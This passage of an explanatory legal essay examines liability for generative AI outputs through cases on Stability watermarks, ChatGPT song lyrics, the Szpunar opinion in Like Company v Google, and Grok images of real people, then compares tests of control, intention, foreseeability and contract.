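This test depends more on the design of the service than on who typed the question. If a company built a chatbot to give readers recognisable versions of news articles so they didn't have to visit the publishers' sites, the first condition would apply even if users requested every one. Filters would not help that company, because meeting either condition is enough. Effective filters would help a provider whose chatbot only occasionally copied an article.

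The early watermarks illustrate how the second condition might work for images, although Szpunar wrote only about press publishers. Stability's filtering for version 2.0 was a real effort but didn't fully succeed, while its filtering for XL apparently did. A court would have to decide how well a measure must work to count as effective, and might expect more from a company that had received many complaints.

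The Munich judges thought that the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows automated analysis of works under certain conditions, did not cover the copies in OpenAI's model. Szpunar thinks the exception generally allows companies to train on protected works, but he advised the court not to decide that question in the Google case because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. If the court later adopted his view, it could undermine the Munich ruling about the model, but not necessarily the one about ChatGPT's answers.

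The opinion does not bind the court. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation. Once the judges rule, the Hungarian court will still have to apply their interpretation to the facts.

### When the user asks for the harm

While the watermarks and lyrics caused commercial harm, disputes over Grok, xAI's chatbot and image generator, concern people whom users have deliberately targeted. In January 2026, many people complained that others were using Grok to make sexualised pictures of them without their consent. X, the social network where Grok is available, warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Later that month, X announced new technical restrictions on how Grok could edit pictures of real people.

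Someone who prompts Grok needs the company's model to make the picture, unlike someone who uploads a picture they already have, but the warning treats the two alike. The restrictions also show that the company could affect what users could make, although they don't prove that the law required it to act earlier.

xAI began suing users in July 2026. The company itself faced suits in Virginia and Oregon in November, and it has also been defending a claim by a British lawmaker. The claims in these suits are allegations, and a newly filed complaint is not a finding against either a user or the company.

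A user can be liable for deliberately making an unlawful picture while xAI is liable for failing to prevent it. A judgment against either one would therefore not clear the other.

The earlier cases suggest what each side could argue about the developer's role. A developer can argue that the user wanted the picture, unlike the watermarks, and that a user who disguised a request to get past a filter provoked the output. A claimant can answer that the model supplied most of the picture, as ChatGPT supplied the lyrics, and that the developer could have blocked undisguised requests. Stability's checks for celebrity names show that a developer can intervene even when a user knows exactly what they want.

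None of the three earlier cases settles these arguments, because they concern trade marks and copyright. Claims over pictures of real people may depend instead on laws about privacy, harassment, consumer protection or product safety. Those laws have their own rules on intention and knowledge, and they differ between the United States and the United Kingdom.

### What terms of service can do

Developers often try to settle responsibility in advance through their terms of service. In *Private Ordering and Generative AI*, Lilian Edwards and colleagues examined the terms of a range of generative AI providers in early 2023. They concluded that providers presented themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines or social networks.

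Stability relied on such terms in court, arguing that users had accepted complete responsibility for their pictures and so would not see a watermark as a message from the company. The judge doubted that the average consumer would read and remember the terms in detail. She held that even for a consumer who did, the terms could not show that Stability had no control over the pictures or had played no active part in making them.

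A contract between the developer and the user may still forbid certain requests, allow the developer to close an account, or require the user to repay the developer if somebody sues over a picture. Consumer law may make these terms unenforceable if they are unfair, but business customers usually have less protection.

A user's agreement with a developer can't take away the claims of people outside that contract. Getty had not agreed that only users would be responsible when its watermarks appeared in outputs, and a songwriter does not give up a claim against OpenAI because somebody else opened a ChatGPT account. A woman who may never have used the service likewise keeps her claim when a stranger uses it to alter her picture.

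Terms can therefore move the cost of an output from one party to another, but they don't determine who caused it. Even the cost may not move in practice. If a developer has to pay a large sum because of something an anonymous user did, it will recover little under the user's promise of repayment unless it can find the user and the user has the money.

### Comparing the tests

Control, intention, foreseeability and contract can lead to different answers about the same output.

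| Test | Watermark after "vector art" | Lyrics after a simple request | Harmful picture that a user requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could control this feature? | The developer | Mainly the developer | Both |
| Who intended it? | Nobody | The user | The user |
| Who could foresee it? | The developer, and users who knew of the problem | Both | Both, once such requests are known to be common |
| Who accepted responsibility by contract? | The user, under terms like Stability's | The user, under similar terms | The user, under similar terms |

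A developer's contract with its customers assigns responsibility the same way whatever happened, which is a good reason not to rely on it for claims by people who aren't party to it. Its terms reflect what the developer wanted its customers to accept, regardless of who could have prevented the result.

Intention is a good test of whether the person who made the request is responsible. It is less useful for deciding whether somebody else is responsible too, as with the lyrics, and it can't settle who is responsible for the watermark, which nobody wanted. If courts required intention from every defendant, nobody would be liable for unspecified features that appear in a picture by accident, however often they appear.

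Control best explains the London and Munich decisions, provided it means control over the particular feature in dispute. A user who asks for a spaceship controls whether the picture shows one but has hardly any control over whether it includes a watermark. Asking who controls the model as a whole would hide this difference. The test is harder to apply when both sides have real control, such as when a user requests a harmful picture that a filter could have blocked.

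Foreseeability helps in those cases. A developer can learn which kinds of request are common and how well its filters handle them. Szpunar's condition about effective measures supports a similar approach, although he stated it in terms of what a provider does rather than what it knows. A court can also ask what the developer should have found out, as Thompson does when he assigns blame.

Curators have played a smaller part in these cases. Stability's training data came from LAION, but the London judge held Stability responsible for failing to remove the watermarked images. In September 2024, a Hamburg court dismissed photographer Robert Kneschke's claim over a picture that LAION had downloaded while building its dataset, because German copyright law has an exception for scientific research. The court ruled only on LAION's copying and did not decide whether a curator is responsible for what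 later models produce.

These cases also do not help the hospital whose image model always draws doctors as men. Getty could sue because it owned a trade mark, and GEMA could sue because it represented songwriters, but nobody owns a right to be depicted as the typical doctor. Advocate General Szpunar writes in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (2026) that intellectual property law can deal with only a small part of AI's consequences. Anyone challenging the model's images in court would need a different kind of claim, perhaps under equality law, and would have to show that the images had caused a harm that law recognises.
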